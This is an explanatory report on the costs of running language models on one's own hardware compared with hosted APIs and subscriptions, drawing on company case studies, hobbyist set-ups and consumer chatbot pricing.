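In July 2026, Peng and colleagues at Pegatron published a comparison of two ways to run a coding agent. Peng, the first author, was the only developer in the study. From 11 May to 7 June, Peng used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.7 and then 4.8 at API prices. From 8 June to 5 July, Peng used Opencode, a free agent that works with many models, and ran GLM-5.1 and then GLM-5.2 on four Nvidia chips in Pegatron's own cluster. Peng worked on the same software throughout, and every change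 had to pass the same automated checks.

Peng produced 76,000 new lines of code in the Claude period and 80,000 in the GLM period, not counting documentation. The table shows what each period cost in US dollars.

| | Claude through the API | GLM on shared chips | GLM on dedicated chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | $8,785 | $2,560 | $10,752 |
| Electricity, upkeep and space | $0 | $893 | $893 |
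| Repair work | $989 | $2,406 | $2,406 |
| Total | $9,774 | $5,859 | $14,051 |
| Compared with Claude | | 40.1% less | 43.8% more |

The last two columns describe the same chips doing the same work. Peng and colleagues valued the four chips at $16 an hour in total, in line with rental prices that summer. If Pegatron reserves them for one developer around the clock, 28 days (672 hours) cost $10,752. If it charges the developer only for a 160-hour working month, the cost is $2,560, and the cluster's other users have to pay for the remaining 512 hours.

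To estimate the repair work, Peng and colleagues counted the commits (saved changes to the code) whose descriptions contained words such as "fix" or "bug". These made up 113 of 246 commits (45.9%) with Claude and 275 of 367 (74.9%) with GLM. They assumed each repair took 15 minutes at $35 an hour, roughly what a senior engineer costs an employer in Taiwan.

GLM-5.2 scored only seven points below Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of fixing real software, but the difference in daily work was much larger. Among the largest changes, repairs made up 15% of commits with Claude and 47% with GLM. The longest run of repairs grew from 18 commits to 58. Peng and colleagues conclude that the local model's main drawback was the strain it put on the developer.

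The study has serious limits. Peng knew what it was testing and wrote the commit descriptions it counted. The two models ran in different agent programs, and Anthropic designs Claude Code to suit Claude. GLM ran only at 4 bits per parameter, with no full-precision version for comparison. But the count may understate GLM's disadvantage, because 47 of Claude's 113 repairs were to the automated tests, and many of those repairs were unrelated to code the model had written. Pegatron also builds AI servers, so it gains when companies buy their own hardware, but the finding that the local model made far more mistakes runs against that interest.

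### How much repair work would erase the saving

On shared chips, Pegatron spent $6,225 less on computing than it paid Anthropic, or $5,332 less after $893 of running costs. But GLM needed 162 more repairs than Claude. The next table shows how much extra repair work would use up the savings. Peng and colleagues tested wages from $27 to $45 an hour, and the last row adds a higher wage.

| Hourly wage | Extra hours that erase $6,225 | Extra hours that erase $5,332 | Minutes per extra repair, after running costs |
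|---|---|---|---|
| $27 | 231 | 197 | 73 |
| $35 | 178 | 152 | 56 |
| $45 | 138 | 118 | 44 |
| $100 | 62 | 53 | 20 |

The study estimates 40.5 extra hours, assuming each repair takes 15 minutes. At Taiwanese wages, repairs would have to take three to five times that long before the saving disappeared. At $100 an hour, it would disappear if each repair took 20 minutes. The 15-minute figure is based on the median time between a repair and the commit before it, so it doesn't reflect the few repairs that take several hours. The median also includes time when the agent was working and the developer was not.

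The 160 hours are a weaker assumption. Peng's agents sometimes ran unattended at night, and Peng and colleagues describe the figure as a billing convention. In the GLM period, Peng worked on 20 days, with a median of 12.4 hours between the first and last commits of the day. Those days add up to about 250 hours, and paying for all of them would cut the saving from 40% to about 25%. By the study's calculation, the saving disappears once one developer has to pay for about 405 of the 672 hours.

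Falling API prices have since weakened the result more than either assumption did. Peng and colleagues calculate that a discount of about 45% on the Claude bill would make the two options equal. At the autumn prices of Claude Opus 5.5, the Claude tokens in their study would have cost about $3,990, or 55% less, assuming cache writes still cost 1.25 times the input price. With repair work, the total would be about $4,980, compared with $5,859 for GLM on shared chips.

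### The same model from a host

Claude's bill was also large because Claude Code processed 15.3 billion tokens, 17 times as many as GLM did. Nearly all of them were re-sent history, which made up 87% of the bill even at the cached price.

GLM processed 901 million input tokens and 5 million output tokens. At a host's list prices, with no discount for repeated text, this would have cost:

900.5 × $1.40 + 5.06 × $4.40 = $1,283

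This is half the cost of the shared chips, before running costs. With the same amount of repair work, hosted GLM would have cost $3,689 in total, 62% less than Claude and 37% less than GLM on Pegatron's own chips. Pegatron therefore saved money by changing models. Running GLM on its own chips cost more than using the hosted version would have, but it kept the source code inside the company's network.

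By the same figures, four chips cost $10,752 for 28 days, as much as hosted GLM for eight developers like Peng, so a company would need roughly that many before it should reserve chips. If the host discounted repeated text by 90%, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.8, each developer's bill would fall to about $300 and the company would need about 36. The chips would also have to keep up when everyone was working at once. Peng and colleagues say that four could not serve 100 developers.

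A company can also divide the work between the two models. Peng and colleagues simulated sending the largest 28% of changes to Claude and the rest to GLM on shared chips. This cost 26% less than using Claude for everything, but 65% of commits were repairs, compared with 49% for Claude alone and 73% for GLM alone.

### Companies with a very large volume

Thomson Reuters, the legal information and news company, runs open models on a scale few companies reach. *Thomson*, a paper its researchers wrote with Imperial College London, describes a system that processed 370 billion tokens between April and August 2026, or nearly 700 billion counting use across the whole company. Thomson Reuters rents its chips in 11 clusters across four regions and two cloud providers. The system served GLM-5.2 for 19.7% less than third-party hosts charged.

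If GLM-5.2 had processed all 700 billion tokens, with two input tokens for every output token, hosts would have charged about $1.7 million at list price. Self-hosting would have saved about $66,000 a month, enough to pay eight full-time administrators at $50 an hour. The real saving was probably smaller, because the system also runs other models and hosts may discount repeated input. The saving is a fair return for a company that already employs administrators, but it isn't a good reason to hire them.

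The paper also describes those engineers' work. A large model could take more than 20 minutes to load, which overloaded the other machines whenever one restarted, so the team rewrote the loading process to take about five. Thomson Reuters kept its training files with one cloud company and rented chips from another, and cloud companies charge for moving data out. The team estimates that storing copies near the chips avoided $1.4 million in these charges between February and August.

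Thomson Reuters also had its engineers retrain an open Chinese model, Qwen3.5-397B, on legal, tax and news work. The model's average score on the company's tests rose from 73.0% to 78.5%, compared with 79.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, but its coding score fell from 43.9% to 39.9%. The final training run cost less than $450,000, but the whole project cost about $40 million, including staff and experiments.

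Estimates of much larger savings usually compare self-hosting with a closed model. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration*, a paper by Airbnb engineers about the company's customer-support assistant, estimates a cost of $6 million a year through an API against $200,000 on Airbnb's own hardware. The paper's appendix gives enough detail to estimate the cost of using a cheap hosted model instead. The assistant handles on the order of 10 million turns a year, and its main model reads about 8,000 tokens and writes 200 up to three times per turn. That is at most 246 billion tokens a year, which would cost about $167,000 at the September average of 68 cents per million. A second model, which writes the replies, would add to this.

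For the main model alone, a hosted open model would cost Airbnb about as much as its own hardware at 10 million turns, and over $800,000 at 50 million. The paper gives only the order of magnitude for the number of turns, but the assistant holds millions of conversations a month, so 50 million may be closer. Either way, most of the thirtyfold saving comes from leaving an expensive closed model.

*The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that running a model on an owned server with eight Nvidia B300 chips cost 2 to 26 times less per token than buying the same model through a cloud API, depending on the model's design and the API's price. Where the saving was twofold, a company that used only a quarter of the server's capacity would instead pay twice the API's price per token.

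### A small model for one steady task

A company with one narrow, repetitive task can use a much smaller model instead of a large general one. *Lev-3B* (Betthauser, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 3 billion parameters, built at the networking company Cisco, that reads computer logs, which are automatic records of a machine's activity. For each group of up to 100 log messages, the model estimates the probability that something is wrong.

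Cisco's team trained the model on logs from three supercomputers and on other decision questions, then tested it against hosted services. Jev, Microsoft Decision-1 and OpenAI Decisions choose between given options, while GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol are general models. The scores are out of 100 and combine the share of real problems a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. The hosted systems saw no examples in advance, and OpenAI Decisions' scores come from a tenth of the test data.

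| System | Score on one of the familiar supercomputers | Score on an unfamiliar system | Cost per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lev-3B, chip reserved for three years | 88 | 43 | $0.11 |
| Lev-3B, chip rented by the hour | 88 | 43 | $0.26 |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | 22 | 14 | $0.23 |
| Jev | 18 | 6 | $0.25 |
| OpenAI Decisions | 19 | 26 | $0.38 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 16 | 22 | $0.85 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19 | 17 | $20.03 |

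On the familiar system, Lev-3B was far better than any of the hosted models. Most of the difference came from training, since the same 3-billion-parameter base model scored zero beforehand. On the unfamiliar system, Lev-3B still had the best score, but it missed 2,105 problems with at least 90% confidence that nothing was wrong. A company therefore could not rely on it for new equipment without further training. It was also worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at identifying which attack technique a log showed. On types of log it had not seen, it was right 42% of the time, compared with 52% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

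The cost figures for Lev-3B assume that the chip is busy every second. A chip reserved for three years costs 43.5 cents an hour, or $10.44 a day, and can handle about 93,500 requests a day if it processes them one at a time. Lev-3B becomes cheaper than GPT-5.6 Luna at about 12,000 requests a day and cheaper than Microsoft Decision-1 at about 46,000, roughly half the chip's capacity. A request can hold 100 log messages, so 46,000 requests could cover 4.6 million messages a day. Large companies produce logs on this scale around the clock, so their load is steady enough to justify a reservation. Processing several requests at once would lower the cost further, but Cisco's team did not test this.

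Airbnb's assistant also does a narrow task. Airbnb's engineers trained their models on past support cases, and correctness on their main test rose from 82.5% to 93%. For writing replies, they chose a model with 80 billion parameters that was right 92.1% of the time. Claude Opus 4 was right 94.8% of the time but was too slow. One in ten of its replies took more than 17.8 seconds, and Airbnb's limit for the whole process was 10 seconds.

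### Bills that companies cannot predict

Some companies consider running models on their own hardware because they cannot predict their bills now that providers charge per token. A change in the price of Microsoft's Cowork was the latest cause of what Allen calls "AI bill shock." Allen gives no company's figures, but Peng's bill for one person's agents was $8,785 in four weeks. At that rate, agents for 100 developers would cost about $879,000 every four weeks.

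Few companies can predict such a bill. Akamai's *The State of AI Inference 2026* (2026) surveyed 200 people who influence how their organisations run AI, and found that 77% of the organisations did not consistently track what each unit of AI work cost. Akamai sells computing for AI, so it benefits from concern about these costs.

A company that owns its hardware knows its costs in advance, even if an agent gets stuck in a loop all weekend. Allen points out that ownership also caps the benefit, because the company cannot get more work out of the machine when it needs to. A slow machine can waste more in salaries than it saves in tokens, since employees have to juggle tasks while they wait for answers. Most companies would do better to limit their spending on hosted models first, by setting a budget for each team, stopping an agent when it reaches a limit, or sending routine work to a cheaper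 model. Allen suggests that providers could also sell prepaid capacity with a hard cut-off, which would make costs as predictable as ownership does.

### Data that may not leave the company

Hosted agents send developers' source code, database designs and logs to the provider. Peng and colleagues say this requires audits under data-protection law, and that keeping the work inside the company's network makes compliance much simpler. In Akamai's survey, 46% of respondents named data leakage as a main risk.

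Akamai also found that 46.9% of teams that hosted their own models used AI for decisions about fraud and risk, compared with 20.9% of teams that relied on APIs or centralised computing. It attributes the difference to the self-hosting teams' control over their data. But banks and insurers may be more likely than other companies both to own servers and to check for fraud, so the survey cannot show that self-hosting caused the difference.

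Keeping data in-house creates its own risks. When several departments share one cluster, their confidential text sits in the same memory and logs. Pegatron isolates its departments with separate networks, encrypted connections and personal access tokens. A company without such controls may keep its data from an outside provider but expose it to employees in other departments.

A contract is often enough for a company worried that a provider might train on its text or process it in the wrong country, and it costs less than a server. The company can agree to business terms that rule out training, or pay a surcharge to have its text processed in one country. It can also buy a closed model through the cloud provider that already stores its data.

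Renting chips in a private part of a cloud gives more protection, because no AI provider receives the text. Thomson Reuters handles data residency rules this way. When its system is busy, it can send American requests to chips in other regions, but it has no route out of a region for data that must stay there, so even a mistake in the settings could not send that data abroad.

Some cases require hardware on the premises. A factory or military network may have no internet connection, and a client's contract may forbid outside companies from processing its data. A government or company may also worry about its cloud provider's home country, since American law can oblige American providers to hand over data they store abroad. These organisations should compare the cost of self-hosting with the cost of doing that work without AI, which makes even an expensive, half-idle server easier to justify.

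### Lock-in, bargaining and models that change

The warning from Thomson Reuters' researchers about depending on a managed service is a good argument against relying on a single closed model, but a weaker one against hosted open models, because a customer can move the model to another host or, if necessary, to its own chips.

Software often locks a company in more than the model does. Claude Code runs only Anthropic's models, and Allen lists dependence on such tools among the things that could stop companies from moving to their own hardware. A company that uses an agent such as Opencode, which accepts models from many sources, keeps its choices open without buying anything. Hardware can also lock a company in, since a three-year chip reservation is a bet that hosted prices won't keep falling as fast as they did in 2026.

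Being able to leave a provider helps a company negotiate. A company in Pegatron's position could have argued for 45% off its Claude bill, the discount at which its own cluster would no longer have been cheaper. To make the threat of leaving believable, the company needs to have tested another model on its own work. It does not need to own chips, since a quote from a hosting provider is enough.

A downloaded model also stays the same until its owner replaces it. This matters to a company that has tested a system and needs it to behave the same way next month. Airbnb's engineers say they use open models partly because they can keep the settings identical in testing and in live use. Thomson Reuters' researchers could not rule out that providers of closed models were adding instructions or routing requests between systems without saying so.

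Some hosted services offer fixed versions, such as the numbered one Cisco's team tested, but the provider decides how long each version stays available. A company that needs the same model for years, for example because a regulator approved it, has a good reason to hold the weights itself. It can still run the model on rented chips, as long as it keeps a copy of the weights. The drawback is that the model falls behind newer ones.

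### How many companies self-host

Surveys give very different answers, because they ask different questions and many of the sponsors sell infrastructure.

| Survey | Who answered | Finding | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akamai, March 2026 | 200 people who influence how AI runs | 46% use one cloud region, 22% several, 19% a mix of cloud, own premises and edge | Cloud use can mean an API or rented chips |
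| Cloudian, February 2026 | 203 IT decision-makers | 79% have moved some AI work out of the public cloud | Covers all AI work, not only language models |
| a16z | Large companies | 44% use Anthropic's models in live products or processes | A company can use hosted and self-hosted models together |

The highest figure, 79%, comes from Cloudian (2026), which sells storage for companies' own data centres. It includes any company that moved one image-recognition program to its own server, even if all its employees use ChatGPT. The results of a Cisco-commissioned survey of 1,201 IT decision-makers favour on-premises hardware, but every respondent's organisation had already trained or adapted a model, which most companies have not done.

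Spending gives a clearer picture. In a survey by the venture capital firm a16z, OpenAI alone received about 56% of what large companies spent on models. The 3.6% of businesses that Ramp found using open-source or Chinese models must include some that use them through hosts. None of these surveys directly measures how many companies run a language model themselves. Akamai's 19% is probably a high estimate of the share that run one partly on their own premises, and its respondents expected that share to stay the same over the next one to two years.

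Analysts disagree about whether this will change. Uptime Institute's *Enterprises will deploy inference in-house* (2026) predicts that few companies will train their own models but that many will run existing ones in-house if they can. Among Akamai's respondents, 19% blamed immature tools for not spreading AI work beyond central clouds, and 16% blamed uncertain costs. Better software could remove the first obstacle, but it would not give a small company enough work to keep a chip busy.

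### Sorting companies

Whether a company gains from self-hosting depends mostly on how much it uses AI. A company that spends a few hundred dollars a month on AI can't save enough to pay for even a few hours of an engineer's time. A team of eight to 36 heavy users of coding agents may have enough work for four reserved chips, and a log-reading task may fill one small chip at 46,000 requests a day.

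The load also has to be steady. A company that is busy for only eight hours on weekdays leaves a reserved chip idle for three-quarters of the week, unless it can postpone some work until night. Patil suggests combining several teams' work on one machine, or using a hosted service that charges per request when traffic is too low. A company can also own enough chips for its constant load and use a hosted service for the peaks.

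Sensitive data makes self-hosting worthwhile only when no contract or private cloud will satisfy the rules for handling it. Existing staff are more often the reason, because the same server costs far less to run for a company that already has people on call.

| Company | Volume and load | Data | Staff | Best choice in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small office | Low, irregular | Ordinary | No administrator | A subscription, or an API |
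| Software company with a few heavy users | Medium, irregular | Source code under normal contracts | Engineers, busy with other work | Hosted models, with an open one for routine work |
| Manufacturer that already runs a cluster | Medium, but other teams fill the chips | Valuable designs | People already on call | An open model on the shared cluster, and a closed one for difficult work |
| Large online service | High, steady and narrow | Customer records | A machine-learning team | A small model trained for the task, on reserved chips |
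| Law firm or clinic | Low | Confidential | Little or none | A hosted service with strict terms, or a private cloud |
| Site with no internet connection | Any | May not leave | Whoever maintains the site | Its own hardware, whatever the price |

Few companies fall into the third and fourth rows, but they buy a great deal of AI. Companies in the second row are the most likely to make a mistake, because they have engineers who could run a server and annoyingly large API bills, and they may compare the price of a graphics card with the list price of the best closed model. They should first try a cheaper hosted model for a month. If that solves the problem, they have no reason to buy the card. If the bill is still above about $41,000 a month, a saving like Thomson Reuters' 19.7% would pay for the administrator they would have to hire.

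## Individuals with the skill to run their own models

A company that self-hosts has to buy or rent a machine and pay someone to look after it. A programmer with a gaming PC or a powerful laptop often already owns the machine, so running a model on it costs only electricity and some wear. Many of these people enjoy the tinkering and wouldn't count their hours as a cost. They can also leave slow jobs running while they sleep. A computer that generates 10 tokens per second is too slow for most coding agents, but it can produce about 216,000 words in eight hours.

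Running a model locally costs much less for someone who already owns the hardware. In *Offline Agentic Coding part 3* (2026), the owner of a MacBook Pro with an M5 Max chip, listed at $4,299, reports running Google's Gemma 4 31B at 10 to 40 tokens per second. If the laptop ran models around the clock for years, a million tokens would cost about $1.50 including its full price, roughly three times what hosts on OpenRouter charged. Electricity alone costs one or two cents an hour, or 7 to 56 cents per million tokens, compared with 38 to 50 cents from a host. Someone who needed the laptop anyway therefore pays about the host's price or less, for a slower service. The owner warns that if heavy use shortens the laptop's life, that will cost more than the electricity.

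*Running LLMs locally vs paying for an API* describes a desktop computer that draws 400 watts while it writes 500,000 tokens a day and then sits idle for eight hours. Its electricity costs $8.60 a month. A host that charges 40 cents per million tokens would charge $6 for the same 15 million tokens a month, so the host is slightly cheaper even if the desktop were free.

### Why people run models at home

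The best evidence about this group's motives comes from r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. For *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), Lee, Howison and their colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments written there between March 2023 and 30 January 2025. They used software to sort the posts into topics, chose the topics relevant to their questions, and read the most discussed threads. The paper gives the size of this sample as 134 posts and 2,270 comments in one place, and as 124 posts and 14,813 comments in another.

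Privacy was a common motive. One member did not want to send code or personal data to "some American company that's getting rich off my data", and another used a model in therapy, where patients' words had to stay private. Members also wanted reliability. One complained that an unannounced change to a provider's API had broken their workflow. Some wanted models without safety filters, for horror stories or erotic role-play. Others liked to experiment, which is easier when another attempt costs almost nothing.

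A hosted open model meets only some of these wishes. It makes experiments cheap, and it may have fewer filters than a closed one. But the host still receives the user's text, sets its own rules and can stop offering the model.

Running a model at home does not guarantee privacy. According to *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026), a study of software for running models on personal computers, confidentiality also depends on how long a program keeps prompts in memory, what it saves to disk, and whether it prevents one connected program from reading another's text. A therapist, for example, would have to check all of these and whether the machine can be reached from the internet.

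The main deterrents were difficult software and weak models. One member asked why running a model was any harder than running a private copy of the Firefox browser. Members also found that open models covered fewer languages and cultures, and that closed models' APIs were cheaper for very long texts. One estimated that Apple hardware with an M4 chip would have to run at full capacity for six years to match the cost of using OpenAI's models.

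Lee and colleagues do not say how many members shared each view, and one researcher coded all the posts. The study left out posts about specific consumer hardware and about operating-system problems, where members would be most likely to discuss costs and failed installations. People who gave up on local models had also mostly stopped posting.

The posts are also nearly two years old. Small models have become much better since January 2025, and graphics cards now cost far more. Verum Research's *What 265 Reddit Posts Reveal About the Local LLM Community* (2026), which covers posts on the forum from May 2026, found that the main frustration was memory. Members thought models with about 27 billion parameters were smart enough, but many had cards with 12 or 16 GB. At 4 bits, such a model's weights take 13.5 GB before the key-value cache, so it doesn't fit on the smaller card and barely fits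 on the larger one.

### Eight billion tokens for $20

One forum member calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home cost $20 in electricity and would have cost $400 through the cheapest API. Eight billion tokens is about 6 billion words, or 60,000 long books.

The claim looks impossible at the speeds people usually quote. At 200 tokens per second, the rate Pan and colleagues assumed for a 32-billion-parameter model on an RTX 5090, the job would take 40 million seconds, or 463 days. At 575 watts, the card would use about $960 of electricity.

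The member must therefore have batched requests or run a job that was mostly reading. A model reads much faster than it writes, so labeling a million documents with one word each takes far less time than writing a million essays.

Batching alone could be enough. In the tests for *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, an RTX 5090 running Qwen3-8B, a small model, generated up to 6,894 tokens per second when it handled many short requests at once. With 128 requests at once, it used 12.6 watt-hours per million tokens. At those rates, 8 billion tokens take a little over 13 days and about 101 kilowatt-hours, which cost $15. If the rest of the computer draws another 100 watts, the total is $20. The RTX 5090 only came out in early 2025, so the member was probably using an older, less efficient card, which means some of the tokens were probably input as well.

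At a saving of $380 per job, a $2,000 card pays for itself after six such jobs, which is 48 billion tokens and about 80 days of continuous use. A $5,000 card takes fourteen jobs, which is 112 billion tokens and more than six months of continuous use. Very few individuals have that much text to process with an 8-billion-parameter model.

At ordinary volumes, a graphics card can take decades to pay for itself. The same guide compares a $2,000 RTX 5090 with GPT-5 nano, a cheap closed model. The card pays for itself in 292 days at 30 million tokens a day, but takes 24 years at 1 million a day. If the card costs $5,000, those times become two years and 60 years.

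### Three home set-ups

The clearest case of a home machine saving money is in *Ditching the cloud for local AI* (Stokel-Walker, June 2026). It describes a set-up of mini PCs, costing about $2,000 each, that ran around the clock and processed 20 to 50 million tokens a day. Over two months this saved about $1,500 compared with GPT-5.4 mini. At that rate, the savings would cover the cost of one machine in under three months, or two in under six.

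Self-hosting saves less when compared with a cheaper host. At 20 cents per million tokens, two months of this work would cost $240 to $600, so one machine would take 7 to 17 months to pay for itself, not counting electricity, which is still a reasonable return. Processing 20 million tokens a day requires an average of 231 tokens per second. A mini PC generates text far more slowly than that for one user, so this work too must consist mostly of reading input or processing requests in batches. The owner found the same machines disappointing for coding and kept paying for subscriptions.

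*The Economics of Owning Your Own Inference* describes an owner with $5,500 of hardware who also pays for a Claude Max subscription for research, code review and other work where quality matters. The hardware consists of a server with four old Nvidia cards, built from second-hand parts for $2,500, and a mini PC with 128 GB of memory. Both machines run small models for bulk work, such as scanning source code and turning blog posts into speech.

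The owner puts the full cost of running an 8-billion-parameter model at $1.28 per million tokens on the server and 90 cents on the mini PC, while hosts charge 5 to 20 cents. The mini PC figure seems to assume a purchase price of $2,000, but the owner elsewhere gives the price as about $3,000, which would raise the cost to about $1.30 per million tokens. Both estimates also assume that the machines run constantly. When idle, the server still uses $38.50 of electricity a month, nearly twice the price of a $20 subscription, and the mini PC uses $4.20.

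Narrating one post, by contrast, uses about 2 cents of extra electricity, while Google's service would charge $4 to $10 for a better voice. Narrating the whole blog through Google would cost $200 to $400, so the owner would have to narrate it all at least eight times to recover $3,000. Because each narration costs so little, the owner now narrates every post and redoes the audio after each edit. The owner would not have paid Google's prices for most of those narrations, so the gain from each of them is somewhere between 2 cents and $4.

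The machines also needed repairs. Two system updates broke the server's graphics driver. Because of one missing setting, the mini PC ran models on its ordinary processor instead of its graphics chip for some time, and the owner noticed only while measuring its speed for the article. Finding the fault took longer than the two-minute fix. Some people enjoy this kind of work, but for anyone else, an afternoon spent on it is worth more than the electricity the mini PC uses in a year of idling.

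The third owner, a programmer called adlrocha, started by pricing a year of work that open models could do. The July 2026 newsletter *The Real Cost of Using AI in 2026* put that work at about 78 million input tokens and 13 million output tokens.

| Way of getting the tokens | Cost |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash from a host | About €13 a year |
| The mix of hosted open models actually used | About €130 a year |
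| A rented chip, 90 hours a month | About €2,300 a year, plus storage |
| An owned server with one graphics card | €2,900, then about €30 a year |

At moderate use of a few hours a day, or a quarter of a million tokens, the server pays for itself in 29 years compared with the €130 mix. It never pays for itself compared with DeepSeek V4 Flash, because its electricity costs more than the hosted tokens. The guide's payback of 292 days assumes 30 million tokens a day, 120 times as much.

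adlrocha already owned a mini PC, bought for about €2,000 a year and a half earlier, and still wants a larger machine. One reason is insurance: a provider may withdraw a model, or a government may block access to it. Part of that protection is free, since anyone can download the weights and keep them on a disk, but a person cut off from hosted services would need a machine to run them on. So far the insurance has also been a good investment, because the same mini PC cost nearly $4,500 by July.

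The other reason is that metered prices make adlrocha ration tokens, choosing a weaker model or running fewer agents to save small amounts. A server at home would remove the reason to ration. In theory, so would setting aside the €2,900 that the server costs for hosted tokens, since it would buy 22 times as many as adlrocha uses in a year. But people don't always treat a budget that way, and adlrocha admits that the rationing is irrational.

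### The subscription as the real alternative

Heavy AI users who want a frontier model can't get one by buying a graphics card. Models that no home machine could run accounted for 91% of adlrocha's bill. For these users, the alternative to hardware is usually a flat subscription, and all three owners kept one.

A $5,000 card costs as much as almost 21 years of a $20 monthly plan, just over four years of a $100 plan, or 25 months of a $200 plan. Subscribers who use the $200 plan fully also get thousands of dollars' worth of frontier tokens each month.

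Even for open models, a flat-rate plan can cost less than the electricity needed to run them at home. In potatolab's *606 Million Tokens for $20*, the owner of a mini PC with 96 GB of memory reports using that many tokens in a month on a $20 plan for open models. That is about 3 cents per million tokens, while the mini PC in the second set-up used 13 cents of electricity to generate a million tokens with a much smaller model. The comparison overstates the plan's advantage, because most of the 606 million tokens were probably input, which is cheaper to process at home too.

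The weakness of subscriptions is that the provider controls how much usage they include. *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI* (Megalaa, Kan and Patel, 2026) explains that each plan works like a monthly allowance of credits, which each model and type of token uses up at a different rate. Subscribers see only a percentage on a meter, and a provider can change the rates without telling them. Anthropic, for example, has a motive to do so, because subscriptions bring in about 10% of its revenue but can take more than 40% of the computing it uses to run models.

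Customer complaints sometimes stop a provider from cutting usage limits. OpenAI planned to reduce the limits on its $200 ChatGPT plan from 29 October 2026 without lowering the price. After a backlash, it instead doubled the limits on its $100, $200 and $500 plans, so subscribers on the $200 plan kept what they had (McNeal, 2026, *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits*). OpenAI did not publish the allowances before or after the change.

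A subscriber who dislikes a change can cancel, and one who fears a price rise can pay for a year in advance, as adlrocha does. Either option costs much less than buying a machine to run models. A local model is a poor substitute for a frontier subscription, but it is a useful backup for simpler work after reaching the subscription's weekly limit.

### What pays and what is a hobby

For someone with the skill, trying a model on a computer they already own is almost always worthwhile. The electricity costs a few cents, and at worst they waste an evening. Programmers also learn how models behave, which may help them at work.

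Buying a machine makes financial sense for someone who already knows they have a large, repetitive job that a small model does well enough and that can run day and night, such as labelling documents, transcribing recordings or generating speech. adlrocha passes on another blogger's advice to build a prototype on an API first, measure the tokens, and only then decide about hardware. By that test, using 30 million tokens a day may justify buying a card, but using a million does not.

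Privacy can justify buying hardware that never pays for itself. A therapist or a journalist with confidential sources may have no acceptable hosted service, so a local model should be compared with doing the work unaided. The same is true for someone who often works without an internet connection, or who needs a model to behave identically for years. A modest machine is often enough for these people, since much of the work is summarising and searching their own documents.

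Buying a graphics card mainly for chat or coding is a hobby, and it is a mistake to expect the savings on API fees to cover its price. The same is true of building a rack of second-hand cards to run the largest model that fits, because the rack is slower and weaker than a hosted model and uses electricity all day. Many hobbies cost more than $5,000, and a gamer also gets a good gaming card.

### How many people do this

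The largest user count is Ollama's. Open Source For You's *Ollama Secures $65M Series B For Local AI Developer Tools* (2026) reports that the program had 8.9 million monthly active developers in July 2026, twice as many as in January.

That number is a poor measure of how many individuals run models at home. Some of these developers use Ollama at work, and someone with two computers may count twice. The Next Web's *Ollama raises $65M as its open-model runner hits nearly 9M developers* explains that Ollama also sells access to larger models on its own cloud, using the same commands. Some users may therefore run little or nothing locally. But the count leaves out people who use only LM Studio or llama.cpp.

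Download figures are less informative than user counts. *Ollama in 2026* reports 52 million downloads a month in early 2026, around ten for every monthly user. One person may try several models in an evening, and automated systems download the same file again every time they rebuild a server. A download also doesn't show whether anyone used the model for more than a few minutes.

Forum counts are lower. The Texas researchers counted 61,408 people who had commented on r/LocalLLaMA in just under two years. A sister forum, r/LocalLLM, has about 279,000 members, of whom 182,000 joined in the past year, according to The Hive Index's *About r/LocalLLM*. Joining takes one click, and many people who run models never join a forum.

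Perhaps a few million people run a model on their own computer in a given month, and a few hundred thousand of them have bought hardware for it. These are reasonable guesses, but no survey has tested them. Ollama's users doubled in the same six months that memory prices rose sharply, which suggests that most of the new users ran models on computers they already owned or on Ollama's cloud.

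## The general public

Someone who has 20 exchanges a day with a chatbot uses about 600,000 tokens a month, if each question and its answer come to 1,000 tokens together. Answers in a chat are usually longer than questions, so the split that Pan and colleagues used, two output tokens for every input token, fits this kind of use. At GPT-5's prices in 2025, the month costs:

0.2 × $1.25 + 0.4 × $10 = $4.25

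A $2,000 graphics card would take 39 years to save its own price, even if its electricity were free.

A recent price cut has made the card a worse buy. On 30 July 2026, OpenAI reduced the price of GPT-5.6 Luna to 20 cents per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI reaches one billion active users* (2026). At those prices, the same month of use costs 52 cents, and a $5,000 card would take about 800 years to pay for itself. Chat apps resend earlier messages with each new one, which adds input tokens. If each day's 20 exchanges formed one conversation, with no discount for repeated text, the monthly bill would rise to $1.66 and the card would still take 250 years to pay for itself.

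Few casual users pay even 52 cents, because the companies that make the largest chatbots give them away.

### Who pays for a free chatbot

More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* (21 October 2026). Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users the same month, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). The two counts are not comparable, since a weekly count may leave out someone who opens an app once a month. Ollama, by comparison, had 8.9 million monthly users in July.

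About one ChatGPT user in twelve pays. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, reports that OpenAI announced in early December that it had more than 100 million paying subscribers, including those on business plans. In February, OpenAI counted more than 50 million consumer subscribers and, separately, more than 9 million paying business users in *Scaling AI for everyone*. The total number of people who pay therefore grew by about 70% in nine months. It appears to have doubled only if the December total is compared with February's consumer subscribers alone.

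The share of ChatGPT users who pay has grown too. It was about 5% in July 2025, and OpenAI then expected it to reach 8.5% by 2030, according to Reuters' *OpenAI projects 220 million paying ChatGPT users by 2030, The Information Reports* (2025). OpenAI has almost reached that share four years early, though the December figure may include more kinds of plan than the forecast did.

Subscribers probably contribute far more revenue than advertisers. If 100 million of them paid an average of only $5 a month, they would bring in $6 billion a year. At the end of August, less than 200 days after the first ads appeared, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion.

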